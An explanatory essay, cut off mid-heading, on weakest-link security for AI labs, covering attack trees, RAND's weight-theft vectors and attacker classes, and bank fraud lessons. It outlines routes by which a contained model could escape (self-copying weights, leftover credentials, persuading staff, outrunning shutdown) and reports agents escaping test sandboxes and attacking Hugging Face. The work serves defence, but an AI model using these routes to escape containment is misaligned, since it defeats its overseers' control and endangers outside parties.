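# Weakest-link security for AI models: allocating defences when people and processes are the easiest way in

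## Why a system is only as secure as its easiest route

Weakest-link security is the principle that a system is only as hard to break as the easiest way of breaking it. Economists and engineers have applied it to sea walls, cash machines and computer networks. Companies that build advanced AI models face the same problem in protecting a model's weights, which an attacker may want to copy, and in containment, which keeps a model inside the computers and tasks that its developers have assigned to it. In both cases, an attacker can ignore the strongest protection if there is an easier way around it.

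### What a lab protects, and from whom

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. They are the product of the developer's spending on data, computing and research. RAND (2024), the American research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model is far cheaper. RAND estimated the cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that such models process. Someone who copies the weights avoids the development costs and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but RAND considered the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights and thought an attacker might infer it from them.

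Nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model. The lab may not even notice the theft, because the original stays where it was. The copy runs on someone else's machines without any contact with the lab, so the lab can't shut it off the way it can close the account of a customer it catches misusing the model on its own service. Whoever holds the copy can also make more that work equally well. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and pointed to press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

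Containment covers the technical and human arrangements that keep a model from acting outside its assigned computers, networks and tasks. It can fail even if the weights never leave the lab, because a model running on the lab's hardware can still act on other people's computers. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes such a failure. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in a test of their hacking ability had broken out of the test's infrastructure and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI then upgraded its test security. In September its AI agents again escaped a sandbox, a closed-off test environment, and the company paused training for the second time, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn,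 2026). The upgrades had presumably made some ways of escaping harder, but they had left at least one that the agents could use.

A lab has three attackers to consider. The outsider starts with no access and has to get in. The insider is an employee, contractor or supplier who misuses their legitimate access, or is tricked or pressured into misusing it. The contained model is already on the lab's own computers and has to get out. A route that is easy for one of them can be useless to another, and a defence that stops one may not stop the others. A guarded entrance keeps out a stranger but not an engineer with a badge, and vetting the engineer does nothing to contain the model.

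Outsider and insider threats overlap, since an outsider's easiest route may well be a person. *Uncertainty in the Weakest-Link Security Game*, by Grossklags and Johnson, discusses why people call the human factor the weakest link. It lists malicious insiders along with three problems that don't require anyone inside to mean harm: lost laptops and storage devices, susceptibility to deception, and insecure habits such as weak passwords.

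### The lowest dike

The economist Jack Hirshleifer gave the weakest link its standard form in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), a paper on public goods, which everyone in a community shares regardless of who paid for them. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good available was the sum of what each person put in. Hirshleifer's counterexample, as retold by Brooks in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, is a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each inhabitant can build a dike along a stretch of coast. If the sea rises, it comes in over the lowest dike and floods the whole island, so everyone's protection equals the height of that dike, and building the others higher adds no protection.

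Besides the weakest-link case, there are two others. In total effort, the older assumption, security depends on the sum of all the protections, while in best shot it depends only on the strongest one. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied all three cases to computer systems and illustrated them with the walls of a city. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments*, gave examples from networks. In the formulas below, x₁ to xₙ are the strengths of the individual protections.

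| Case | Protection of the whole | City wall | Computer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | One wall, as strong as its builders' combined work | A shared file transfer, whose speed depends on what all the machines contribute |
| Weakest link | min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | One wall of uneven height, which fails at its lowest point | A company network that a single weak password opens |
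| Best shot | max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | Several walls, of which only the highest matters | Internet backbone links, where traffic gets through as long as one path survives |

Suppose a defender has three protections with strengths of 2, 5 and 9 and can add one more unit of strength. Under total effort, the system's security is the sum of the three, so it rises from 16 to 17 wherever the unit goes. Under best shot, security equals the strongest protection, so the unit should go to the 9, raising it to 10. Under weakest link, security equals the weakest protection, so it stays at 2 unless the unit goes there. A defender who mistakes one case for another can therefore use the entire budget without effect. This mistake is easy to make in the weakest-link case because the strong protections are often the ones that engineers find interesting.

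Varian also examined how reliability changes as more people share responsibility. Suppose each person values a working system at 1 and bears a personal cost cᵢ per unit of effort. Let P(x) be the probability that the system holds at effort level x, with each extra unit of effort helping less than the last. A person stops adding effort when the gain from one more unit, P′(x), has fallen to cᵢ. In the weakest-link case, nobody gains by making more effort than the least careful person, so the best level the group can settle at is where P′(x) equals the highest cost in the group. If everyone's costs are identical, adding people doesn't change this level. If costs vary, adding people with costs drawn from the same range tends to raise the highest cost, which lowers effort and reliability. In the total-effort case, the level depends on the lowest cost, which tends to fall as people are added, so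 reliability improves. A lab therefore has a reason to care how many people can reach the weights even if it trusts its staff, because each additional person may be someone who finds being careful especially burdensome.

A lab can fix its weakest defence more easily than Hirshleifer's islanders can, because its management controls one budget and can order the work done. The islanders decide separately, and much of the economics concerns whether they will contribute at all. The same problem arises among a lab's staff, who choose for themselves how closely to follow a procedure, and between labs that hold comparable models, where one company's weak protection can undo another's spending.

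### When the minimum applies

The sea floods over the lowest dike without any skill, but a thief has to find the weakest point, so the minimum formula holds only if the attacker can compare routes. Grossklags and Johnson's definition includes this condition, stating that an attacker who has approached the target can identify its least protected point. An attacker who cannot tell the three protections above apart, and who gets only one try, faces an average strength of 16 divided by 3, a little over 5. Adding one unit to any of the three then raises that average by the same amount. This is total effort again, in the form that Grossklags and colleagues use, which divides the sum by the number of participants. Few attackers worth worrying about are so limited. One who can look around first, or try again after failing, faces a strength closer to the minimum.

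The formula also applies only when any one route is enough for the attacker to succeed. If an attacker must complete several steps, such as reaching a storage system and obtaining a key, the effort for each step adds up, and hardening either step helps. As Varian noted, most real systems mix the two cases, so the attacker picks the route whose steps take the least total effort. Attack trees are diagrams that track this by breaking a goal down into alternatives and joint steps.

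The last condition is that the defender cannot block all the routes at once. Brooks objects that the island example does not meet it, because an owner could build a dike all the way round his own land, along the inner border as well as the shore. Brooks imagines a square island split between two owners, each with a shoreline as long as two sides of the square. Their shared border is as long as one side. An owner who builds three sides of dike instead of two, half as much again, no longer depends on his neighbour. This protects him but is wasteful for the island as a whole, since the two separate efforts need five sides of dike where a joint one needs four.

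A lab can try to protect every route to a model's weights at once by putting a common layer of defence around them. Weights suit this approach fairly well. RAND points out that most uses of a model do not require the ability to read out all its weights, so a lab can keep them behind interfaces that resist copying. It adds that their size, which runs to terabytes, makes unauthorised copying easier to spot or prevent. However, customers expect the model to be online at all hours, which limits how far a lab can isolate it. Algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind a model, are much harder to protect this way. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights, which a lab can isolate as discrete files, with insights, which sit in code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

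Even a good ring has gates, though, and people look after the gates. Banks found out what that means some decades ago.

### Cash machines and broken codes

In 1992 a large group of British bank customers went to the High Court in London over cash-machine withdrawals they said they had never made. The banks maintained that their systems did not make mistakes. The customers' side retained Ross Anderson, then a research student at Cambridge, as an expert. He published what he learned in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993), drawing also on interviews with former bank employees and criminals, statements from the plaintiffs and other victims, a literature search, and his earlier work designing cryptographic equipment for the financial sector. In a later talk, *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail*, Anderson (2015) said that 2,000 people had sued 13 banks for £2 million.

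Anderson found mostly theft by staff and careless procedure, although the designers of the cash machines had prepared for an opponent with the skills of a government signals agency. A bank with 50,000 employees that handed out cards and PINs through its branches could expect staff to steal them about twice every business day. One clerk issued himself an extra card on a customer's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200 each. The bank did not believe the customer when she complained, and the theft came to light only because the clerk confessed. Thieves who intercepted mail accounted for an estimated 30% of all UK payment-card losses, and Anderson called most banks' postal controls "dismal".

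One bank had kept its losses down by requiring two people to handle unissued cards and PINs. Then a protégé of the deputy managing director sent out a circular abolishing the rule to cut costs. The bank didn't reduce staff, so it saved nothing, and its losses went up tenfold. Managers in the affected departments could see what was happening but said nothing because they feared for their careers.

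Anderson concludes that technical loopholes in the banks' encryption had not added significantly to the crime figures, though he gives no overall percentage. He lists many weaknesses in the encryption products and in how banks used them, but reports that only two led to actual losses, and he thought both could equally well be called implementation failures. He quotes a Canadian bank's study that put the price of finding an important interbank key, by trying every possibility, at about £30,000 of specialist computer time, well within the means of organised crime. But thieves had cheaper methods, such as standing in a queue and watching customers type their PINs.

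The banks even had a common layer of defence available, a security module, which Anderson describes as a PC in a safe. It held the keys so that programmers saw them only in encrypted form. By late 1990, only about 300 of the at least 1,000 bank processing centres that needed a module had bought one. Where banks did install modules, the failures shifted to the people handling them. At one bank, the rules required two people to keep the two master key chips apart. But the staff had turned over since the chips were last needed and nobody knew what to do, so a maintenance engineer received both.

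Anderson's findings may not fully apply to AI. He was working for one side in a lawsuit, and his cases came from people who had noticed a loss or taken part in a theft, so he could have missed technical attacks that went undetected. He also contrasts broken encryption with all other failures, which include programming errors as well as untrustworthy staff. One such error led a small institution to give all its customers the same PIN. The bigger difference is that a lab with frontier weights may really face a signals agency, the kind of opponent Anderson criticised banks for imagining they had.

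But an attacker with more resources can use more routes and still has the easy ones. A senior scientist from America's National Security Agency told a Cambridge workshop in 1993, after hearing Anderson's results, that the vast majority of security failures occur in the details of implementation. The experts consulted for Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' 2026 study rated weaknesses in personnel and process as highly feasible to exploit for all five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the best-resourced states. These ratings agree with what happened at the banks, though they probably overstate somewhat how feasible it is to steal weights this way, because the experts were judging the theft of algorithmic insights, where people matter more.

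Under the minimum formula, a defender in this position should spend on the easiest route until it is as hard for the attacker as the next easiest. This assumes that the defender knows how hard each route is, and that spending on people and procedures makes them reliably harder to get past. The bank with the two-person rule had achieved that until one circular undid it. If people and procedures are the easiest way to reach a model's weights, or for the model to escape containment, where should the defender spend next?

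## Listing the routes to the weights and out of containment

To find the easiest route, a defender has to list the others too, and only then can they make it harder. The usual tool is the attack tree, which breaks the attacker's goal into ways of reaching it, then breaks each of those down in the same way. It resembles the fault trees that engineers were already using to trace how machines break down. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey of such methods, credits Salter and colleagues with the name "attack tree", but most people attribute the idea to the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who explained it in a magazine article, *Attack Trees* (1999).

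### Schneier's safe

Schneier's first example is a tree for opening a safe. That goal sits at the top of the tree and is called the root. A burglar can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it opens easily later. Any one of these is enough, so the root is an OR node. The burglar can learn the combination by finding it written down or by getting it from the owner, perhaps by eavesdropping. Eavesdropping is an AND node because the burglar must both listen in and get the owner to say the combination aloud. The branches end in leaves, which are actions simple enough to judge directly.

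The analyst gives each leaf a value and works upward to the root. If the value is the attacker's cost, a set of alternatives costs as much as its cheapest member, and a set of joint steps costs the sum of its members. Other values follow other rules, and *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Budde and Stoelinga, 2021) gives several of them. In the table, a node's children are the nodes directly below it.

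| Value at the node | Alternatives | Joint steps |
|---|---|---|
| Is the attack possible? | Yes, if any child is possible | Yes, if all children are possible |
| Lowest cost | Cheapest child | Sum of the children |
| Lowest skill needed | Least demanding child | Most demanding child |
| Shortest time, working in parallel | Fastest child | Slowest child |
| Chance of success of the likeliest attack | Likeliest child | Product of the children |

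Schneier supposes that a burglar wants to open a safe and has no special equipment. The cheapest route is to bribe the person who knows the combination, for $20,000. The safe's owner could raise that person's pay enough that a bribe would have to be $80,000. But the burglar could then presumably hire thugs to threaten the person for $60,000. The pay rise would therefore add only $40,000 to the cost of opening the safe, and a smaller rise that brought the bribe to $60,000 would add the same amount.

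The prices are invented and apply only to a burglar without equipment. One who already owns cutting gear has a route that the pay rise does not affect. The same tree can therefore lead to different conclusions for different attackers. Schneier remarks that bored graduate students studying a system will seldom use bribery or blackmail, whereas organised criminals can afford expensive attacks and will risk prison.

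His second example is PGP, a program for encrypting e-mail. Its users worried about whether their keys should be 1,024 or 2,048 bits long, since a longer key makes the cipher harder to break. In Schneier's tree for reading an encrypted message, breaking the cipher is only one of many options. An attacker can also watch the recipient's screen, capture or guess the passphrase that protects the key, or tamper with the program on the recipient's computer. All of these are easier than breaking the cipher, so a longer key leaves the cost at the root unchanged. Schneier compares the longer key to planting one enormous stake in the ground and hoping the enemy runs into it, when a lower fence all the way round would give better protection.

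### The cheapest route and the most profitable one

An attacker may not choose the cheapest route if it seldom works. Buldas, Laud and colleagues, in *Rational Choice of Security Measures via Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, studied a software company that feared a competitor would steal its unfinished code and bring out the product first. They had analysed a real company and changed the figures to protect it. For each route they estimated the attacker's cost C, the probability of success p, and the penalties the attacker could expect after a success (π) and after a failure (π⁻), allowing for the chance of never getting caught. With a gain G from the stolen code, the attacker's expected profit is

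p(G − π) − (1 − p)π⁻ − C.

They set G at $6 million, which gives these results for the theft itself:

| Route | Cost | Chance of success | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe a programmer | $1,000,000 | 9% | −$561,000 |
| Attack the network | $11,000 | 0.27% | $4,289 |
| Rob the office | $101,000 | 45% | $2,489,000 |

The robbery costs the attacker about nine times as much as a network attack but is worth several hundred times more, so a company that looked only at the attacker's costs would guard its network instead. After the theft, the competitor must still spend about $1 million turning the code into a product, and risks a lawsuit. This cuts the scheme's expected profit to $319,000. Buldas and colleagues then compare two security packages. The first costs $2 million and halves the chance that the robber gets the code, which turns the attacker's expected profit into a loss of $896,000.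 The second costs $1 million and doubles the attacker's expected penalties, but leaves an expected profit of $219,000, so the company should buy the more expensive package.

These figures are one expert's guesses, and the method assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently. It also assumes that the attacker wants money, but a state that wants a model's weights for its intelligence services may attack even at a financial loss.

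### Steps that get counted twice

Two analysts can draw the same attacks as different trees. One might write "enter the building, then take a laptop or a disk", while the other might list the laptop theft and the disk theft as separate attacks, each beginning with entry to the building. *Foundations of Attack Trees* (Mauw and Oostdijk, 2005) formally defines a tree as representing a set of attacks, where each attack is the collection of leaves that the attacker has to complete. Two trees are equivalent if they represent the same set. Some researchers use other definitions, according to *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling*, but this one lets analysts check whether a calculation depends on how the tree was drawn.

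The attacker's lowest cost passes the check. If entering the building costs a, taking the laptop costs b, and taking the disk costs c, the first drawing gives a + min(b, c) and the second gives min(a + b, a + c), which are always equal. Mauw and Oostdijk showed that any value passes if its two rules have this property, called distributivity.

The cost of defending against every attack fails the check. To stop one attack, the defender blocks whichever step is cheapest to block, and to stop them all, the defender adds up those costs. Suppose that locking the building costs 3, securing the laptops costs 5 and securing the disks costs 5. The first drawing gives min(3, 5 + 5) = 3. The second gives min(3, 5) + min(3, 5) = 6, because it counts the same lock twice. The lock is a common layer, and a defender who prices the fixes attack by attack will overestimate its cost.

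The calculated cost of an attack can also be wrong when subgoals share a step. In an example from Budde and Stoelinga, an attacker must achieve two subgoals. The first requires a step costing 3 or one costing 1, and the second requires that same step costing 1 or another costing 4. The upward rule picks the cheapest step for each subgoal and gives a total of 2, but the attacker performs the shared step only once, so the true cost is 1. Stealing an administrator's password that opens two systems would be such a step. If the defender removes the shared step, the cheapest remaining attack costs 3 + 4 = 7, seven times as much.

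Budde and Stoelinga prove that finding the cheapest attack in an attack tree is NP-hard when branches share steps, so no known method is fast for every large tree. They also give an exact algorithm that works well on many trees in practice. For a small tree, an analyst can list the attacks and compare them.

### A tree for copying the weights

RAND lists 38 attack vectors for stealing model weights, in nine categories. It drew them from published work and interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies. RAND included a vector if it found a real attack that used it, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for real but non-public uses. Most of this evidence comes from attacks on other kinds of system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights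 up to December 2025.

A vector is usually only part of a route. RAND counts one as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if more steps must follow. The outline below arranges RAND's categories as a tree, with the number of vectors in brackets, and adds the step of taking the copy away. Shostack (2014), in *Threat Modeling*, warns that outlines often don't make clear whether an attacker needs every item under a heading or just one, so a label on each heading shows which applies.

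- **Copy the weights** (all of these)
  - **Reach a copy** (any one of these)
    - Run unauthorised code (4)
    - Undermine the system that controls access (4)
    - Exploit weaknesses specific to AI systems (3)
    - Misuse someone's login credentials (4)
    - Go round the main protection: a misconfiguration, a spare copy, a less secure way in (3)
    - Recruit, pressure or place a person (5)
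    - Come through a supplier (3)
    - Get physical access to machines or buildings (7)
    - Reach isolated networks, or pick up signals and conversations (3)
  - **Take the copy away** (any one of these)
    - Over a network
    - On a physical device

The outline contains 36 of the 38 vectors. The other two, model extraction and model distillation, belong in a separate tree because the attacker uses the model's answers to reconstruct or imitate it and doesn't need to reach a stored copy.

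People, physical access and suppliers account for 15 of RAND's 38 vectors. Ways around the main protection add three more, usually because someone set up a system wrongly or forgot about a copy. RAND also lists social engineering (tricking staff) under credentials, which brings the total to 19, half the list. A lab would still face most of these 19 if it fixed every flaw in its own software.

However, the count depends on how finely RAND divided each category. Armed break-ins and military takeovers are separate entries, while social engineering is a single one, and one of the supplier vectors concerns code that the lab builds into its own software. The list shows how varied the routes are but not which are easiest, and RAND scores feasibility separately. Know-how requires a separate list, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 vectors for it.

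A shared layer of defence, such as monitoring for large transfers at the exit, could go in the second half of the outline. But it covers every route only if every copy of the weights is behind the same exit. A spare copy in another data centre or with a supplier has its own exit, so the tree needs a separate branch for it.

### A tree for leaving containment

RAND's list covers the ways thieves could steal the weights. Several of its categories also apply to a contained model, but the model starts on the inside, and the analyst first has to decide what counts as getting out. It could mean reaching the internet, entering another of the lab's systems, or changing files unrelated to the assigned task. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) suggests describing each threat by its actor, path, boundary crossed, target component and resulting harm, along with the control that should stop it, the evidence that this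 control works, and the risk that remains.

- **Act outside the assigned computers, networks or tasks** (all of these)
  - **Cross a boundary** (any one of these)
    - Through a flaw in the software that encloses the model
    - Through permissions or connections broader than anyone intended
    - With login credentials left within its reach
    - Through a supplier's system connected to the enclosure
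    - Through a person who grants it access or acts on its behalf
    - By copying its own weights to another computer
  - **Do so before anyone stops it** (any one of these)
    - Nobody notices in time
    - Someone notices but cannot halt it in time

Physical access is mostly not an escape route for a model, because a model without a robot body needs a person to open a door. That person may be malicious, deceived or in a hurry. The second heading matters because detection and shutdown can form a layer of defence shared across routes. If they work fast enough, a flaw in the enclosure need not lead to an escape.

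The two trees connect at the branch where the model copies its own weights. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) singles this threat out because it takes the model out of the developer's control entirely. An analyst can attach the whole first tree under this branch. Schneier recommends reusing trees like this because whoever draws the larger tree needs only the value at the smaller one's root. But that value assumes a particular attacker, and a model already running on the lab's machines has different strengths from a burglar or a foreign agency, so the analyst should value the leaves again before attaching the tree.

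### How a list goes wrong

Shostack gives the example of a safe that a burglar could open by pouring liquid nitrogen on the metal and hitting it with a hammer. If a tree omits this attack, a reader can't tell from the tree alone that it is missing, because nobody can know how many branches there should be. Schneier recommends giving the tree to someone else to add to, and repeating this over several months if necessary. RAND assumes that state attackers have methods unknown to the experts it consulted, so even a well-reviewed tree may lack some branches.

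An uneven tree at least gives a clue to where threats may be missing. Shostack examined a published diagram of threats to SSL, the system that secures web connections, and found many branches for server configuration and none for the user's side. A lab's tree is likely to have a similar gap if the software team draws it alone, with perhaps twenty kinds of software flaw and a single leaf marked "insider". Shostack suggests people, process and technology as possible first branches, which forces someone to fill in the first two. This might have helped the British banks, whose designers had prepared mainly for codebreakers.

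Involving more people helps with finding attacks but apparently not with arranging them into a tree. Shostack describes a team that drew threat trees for American elections. They collected many problems from published work, brainstorming and their own research. They tried to sort these into a tree in a group session, but that failed, so individuals drew the trees instead. The six trees they produced included separate ones for attacks on voting equipment, the voting process and audits.

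Each attacker goal needs its own attack tree. Schneier's PGP tree covers reading a message, and he treats forging a signature or altering a message unnoticed as different goals. If a lab draws a single tree for "steal our technology", the cheapest branch might be a conversation with a researcher about training methods. The root's cost would then equal that branch's low cost, and further protection for the weights would appear worthless because it wouldn't raise the root's cost, even though the conversation would not give the thief the weights. An analyst can catch this mistake by checking whether completing each branch would achieve the goal at the root.

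Analysts may also delete too much. When a safeguard blocks an attack, Shostack advises keeping the branch and marking it as blocked, so that later readers can see that someone considered the attack and can test whether the safeguard still works. The bank that abolished its two-person rule for handling cards and PINs might have noticed what it was giving up if a diagram had shown which thefts the rule prevented.

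### Maps that include people

Brainstorming finds only the attacks that people can imagine. The TREsPASS research project started from this problem. The European Union funded it from November 2012 to October 2016, according to its official record, *Technology-supported Risk Estimation by Predictive Assessment of Socio-technical Security*. In the project's method, an analyst maps the organisation and software finds the attacks. *Keeping unwanted trespassers out of your information*, an article by CORDIS, the EU's research information service, describes a map of people, objects, data and places, the connections between them, and the rules about who may go where. An "attack navigator" combines the map with a profile of the attacker's skills and resources, and searches for routes much as a car's navigation system does. The project also used social science to estimate how likely people are to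 be deceived, CORDIS adds.

*How to Generate Security Cameras* (Gadyatskaya, 2015) gives an example of such a search. A sensitive document is in a locker in a manager's office, and the attacker is an employee on the same floor. The employee could go to the locker and open it, after finding the key. The manager also has access to the document, so the program adds the manager as an alternative route. The employee could befriend, bribe or coerce the manager, or hire someone to pose as a senior executive who needs the document. A software team might forget this route, but the program includes it because the map records the manager's access in the same way as the locker's location.

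Gadyatskaya also proposes adding defences to the tree, which makes it an attack-defence tree. Each defence goes beneath the attack it should stop, and the ways of defeating it go beneath the defence. An attacker can defeat an access rule either by satisfying it, for example by getting the key, or by breaking whatever enforces it, such as the lock. For the bank, the two-person rule would go beneath "clerk steals a card and PIN". An analyst could then add "two clerks work together" and "manager abolishes the rule" beneath the two-person rule.

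The generated tree depends on the map. *A Survey of Automatic Generation of Attack Trees and Attack Graphs* (2023) describes how fixed rules turn the recorded connections and access policies into sets of actions, then join these into a tree. A spare copy of the weights that nobody put on the map will therefore be missing from the tree. The only defences on Gadyatskaya's map are access rules, so someone must add security cameras and other controls separately. The map also has no information about how locks fail, so "break the lock" remains a single leaf until an expert expands it. Christian Probst, a TREsPASS researcher, told CORDIS that exact numbers are usually impossible to obtain but that the analysis helps compare options.

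### Failures without an attacker's step

Protection can also weaken without anyone attacking it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) looked for methods that could find such weaknesses in an AI company. It set fault trees aside because they trace an accident to the failure of particular parts and assume a clear triggering event. Hazards can also come from the way parts interact when each is working properly.

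One of the methods they chose, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, begins with the losses the organisation cannot accept and the conditions that could lead to them. The analyst then draws who controls what and what information comes back to each controller. For each instruction a controller can give, the analyst asks what would happen if it were missing, wrong or late. For example, a monitor may raise the alarm and the right person may decide to shut down an AI agent, but if approval takes too long, the order arrives after the damage is done. No part has broken, so a fault tree would not show the failure. The containment tree above has a place for the delay, but drawing the tree would not reveal the cause of the delay.

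Carlucci and colleagues combined this with two other methods. Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis checks an organisation's written plans for unassigned duties and unreviewed decisions. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method looks at how ordinary work varies over time. Staff may grant a few more exceptions each month while reviewers get busier and drop alarms that never seem to find anything. Each change looks reasonable, but they all come from the same pressures, so several safeguards can weaken together. An attack tree that treated those safeguards as independent would overestimate the protection they provide.

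At the bank with the two-person rule, these methods would have led an analyst to ask who could abolish the rule and how that person would learn that losses had risen.

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts would plausibly find different hazards in the same documents, and they do not rank the ones they found. Functional resonance analysis also assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it can miss an opponent who adapts to the safeguards. A lab facing deliberate attackers therefore still needs the tree, but it can add each lapse the hazard analysis finds beneath the safeguard that lapse would disable. These lapses matter because an attacker who only has to wait for one may need very few resources.

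## Estimating what each route costs the attacker

Schneier's burglar turned to bribery only because he had no cutting gear. The values on an attack tree thus depend on the attacker, so RAND began by sorting attackers into five operational capacity categories (OC1 to OC5), according to the people, time, money and access they can bring to a single operation.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Starting position | Examples |
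|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure or, for an insider, access | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
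| OC4 | 100 people from various professions, a year | Up to $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure built over decades | The top priorities of the most capable states |

RAND estimates that the leading states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but OC5 operations are rare. Each class by definition has all the capacities of the classes below it, so a stronger attacker can use every route open to a weaker one, as well as others.

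OC3 fits this scheme least well because it includes insiders. A disgruntled engineer can use existing access to the building and its systems, without ten accomplices or a million dollars. RAND puts insiders and criminal groups together because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the protections only partly overlap.

### How the experts scored the routes

RAND's 32 interviewees included six government specialists in information security, six prominent figures from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. Eight were senior security staff at frontier AI companies, six held other senior posts there, and four were independent AI experts who had worked at such organisations. RAND first asked for their estimates, then showed them draft scores and invited corrections, and then held workshops where they could debate. Most commented on fewer than half of the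 38 attack vectors. RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong, and it overruled anyone who called an attack infeasible for a class of attacker that had already carried it out.

The scores run from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, each further point adds 20 percentage points, and 5 means more than 80%. RAND describes each score as a "center of mass" of expert opinion. It is not a strict average, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers.

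A score is the chance that one operation of a given class can carry out one attack against one arbitrary target. It accounts for whether the weakness exists, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would go ahead given the cost and risk. Because the score reflects cost without stating it as a sum of money, an analyst can use it in the probability rows of the attack-tree calculation but not in the row for lowest cost.

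The experts assumed that the victim was an average technology company with only basic, widely available security, equivalent to SL1, the lowest of RAND's five security levels. For attacks on a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, they assumed that the victim had that defence. A lab with better protection should be harder to attack than the scores suggest, though more so on some routes than others. If it updates all its software promptly, attacks on outdated software become much less likely to work, but its employees remain as open to bribery as before. Routes that exploit people may therefore rank higher at a well-defended lab than they do in RAND's ranking.

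### Tricking people, recruiting them and breaking in

The table gives RAND's scores for social engineering, its five human-intelligence vectors (which involve recruiting, pressuring or placing people) and its four vectors that run unauthorised code. A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about.

| Attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tricking people** | | | | | |
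| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Human intelligence** | | | | | |
| Bribing or persuading an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Blackmailing or threatening an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a candidate in a job | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Financial or legal leverage over the organisation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Access that the organisation approves | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| **Software** | | | | | |
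| Flaws with a fix that the victim has not installed | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Known flaws without a full fix | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| A ready supply of zero-days | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The easiest route differs by attacker class. An amateur has little hope of bribing or blackmailing anyone, but has roughly an even chance of tricking an employee or exploiting outdated software. Bribery and extortion become likely to work for OC3 attackers, though social engineering still scores higher. States can also place their own people in jobs. Of the 38 vectors in the full list, nine score 5 for OC4 and twenty score 5 for OC5. A 5 is the highest score and covers any chance of success above 80%, so the scores can't identify a single easiest route for the strongest attackers.

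These scores only partly support the common view that people are the weakest link. Tricking staff scores at least as high as any other vector for every class of attacker. Recruiting staff scores no higher than the best software attack for any class, and lower for three of the five.

Each score in the OC3 column refers to whichever OC3 attacker would be best at that attack. For example, one score may describe a criminal group and the next an employee. No single attacker is likely to have all the abilities in the column, so a lab that treats the column as one opponent will overestimate that opponent.

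The experts largely agreed about digital attacks, which include social engineering, but their answers varied widely on human intelligence, physical access, supply chains, and unusual ways into networks and data. They also agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about states. Comparing the difficulty of attacking software with that of tricking someone is therefore fairly reliable, but comparing it with that of bribing someone is much less so, especially when the attacker is a state. RAND found growing agreement that insiders are a significant risk and deserve significant effort, but this doesn't settle how often bribery would work. Only two of the 32 experts specialised in insider threats.

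The 2026 study of algorithmic insights gives a partial check on the 2024 scores. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, three with a background in human-intelligence attacks. As in 2024, the experts rated social engineering feasible even for amateurs, but they also said this of attacks through compromised software suppliers. The 2024 scores gave an amateur at most a 20% chance of using a supplier's code against a lab. Ratings may differ because know-how is stored in more places than weights are. The 2026 method may also contribute to the difference. The experts answered yes or no on feasibility, and the researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale, which reflects how many experts called an attack feasible rather than how often it would succeed.

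### From scores to routes

An attacker who needs several vectors must succeed with each one. Suppose a route needs three vectors, each with a 70% chance of success and so a score of 4. If the vectors are independent, the whole route works 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34% of the time. A lab can therefore be harder to steal from than the high scores of the individual vectors suggest.

A lab that meets RAND's standard could still be vulnerable to an attack that fails most of the time, if enough people attempt it. RAND counts an attack as feasible for a class, and assigns defences against it, only if it scores above 1. An attack with a 10% chance of success scores 1, so it doesn't qualify. But if ten attackers try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

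### What exploits and bribes cost

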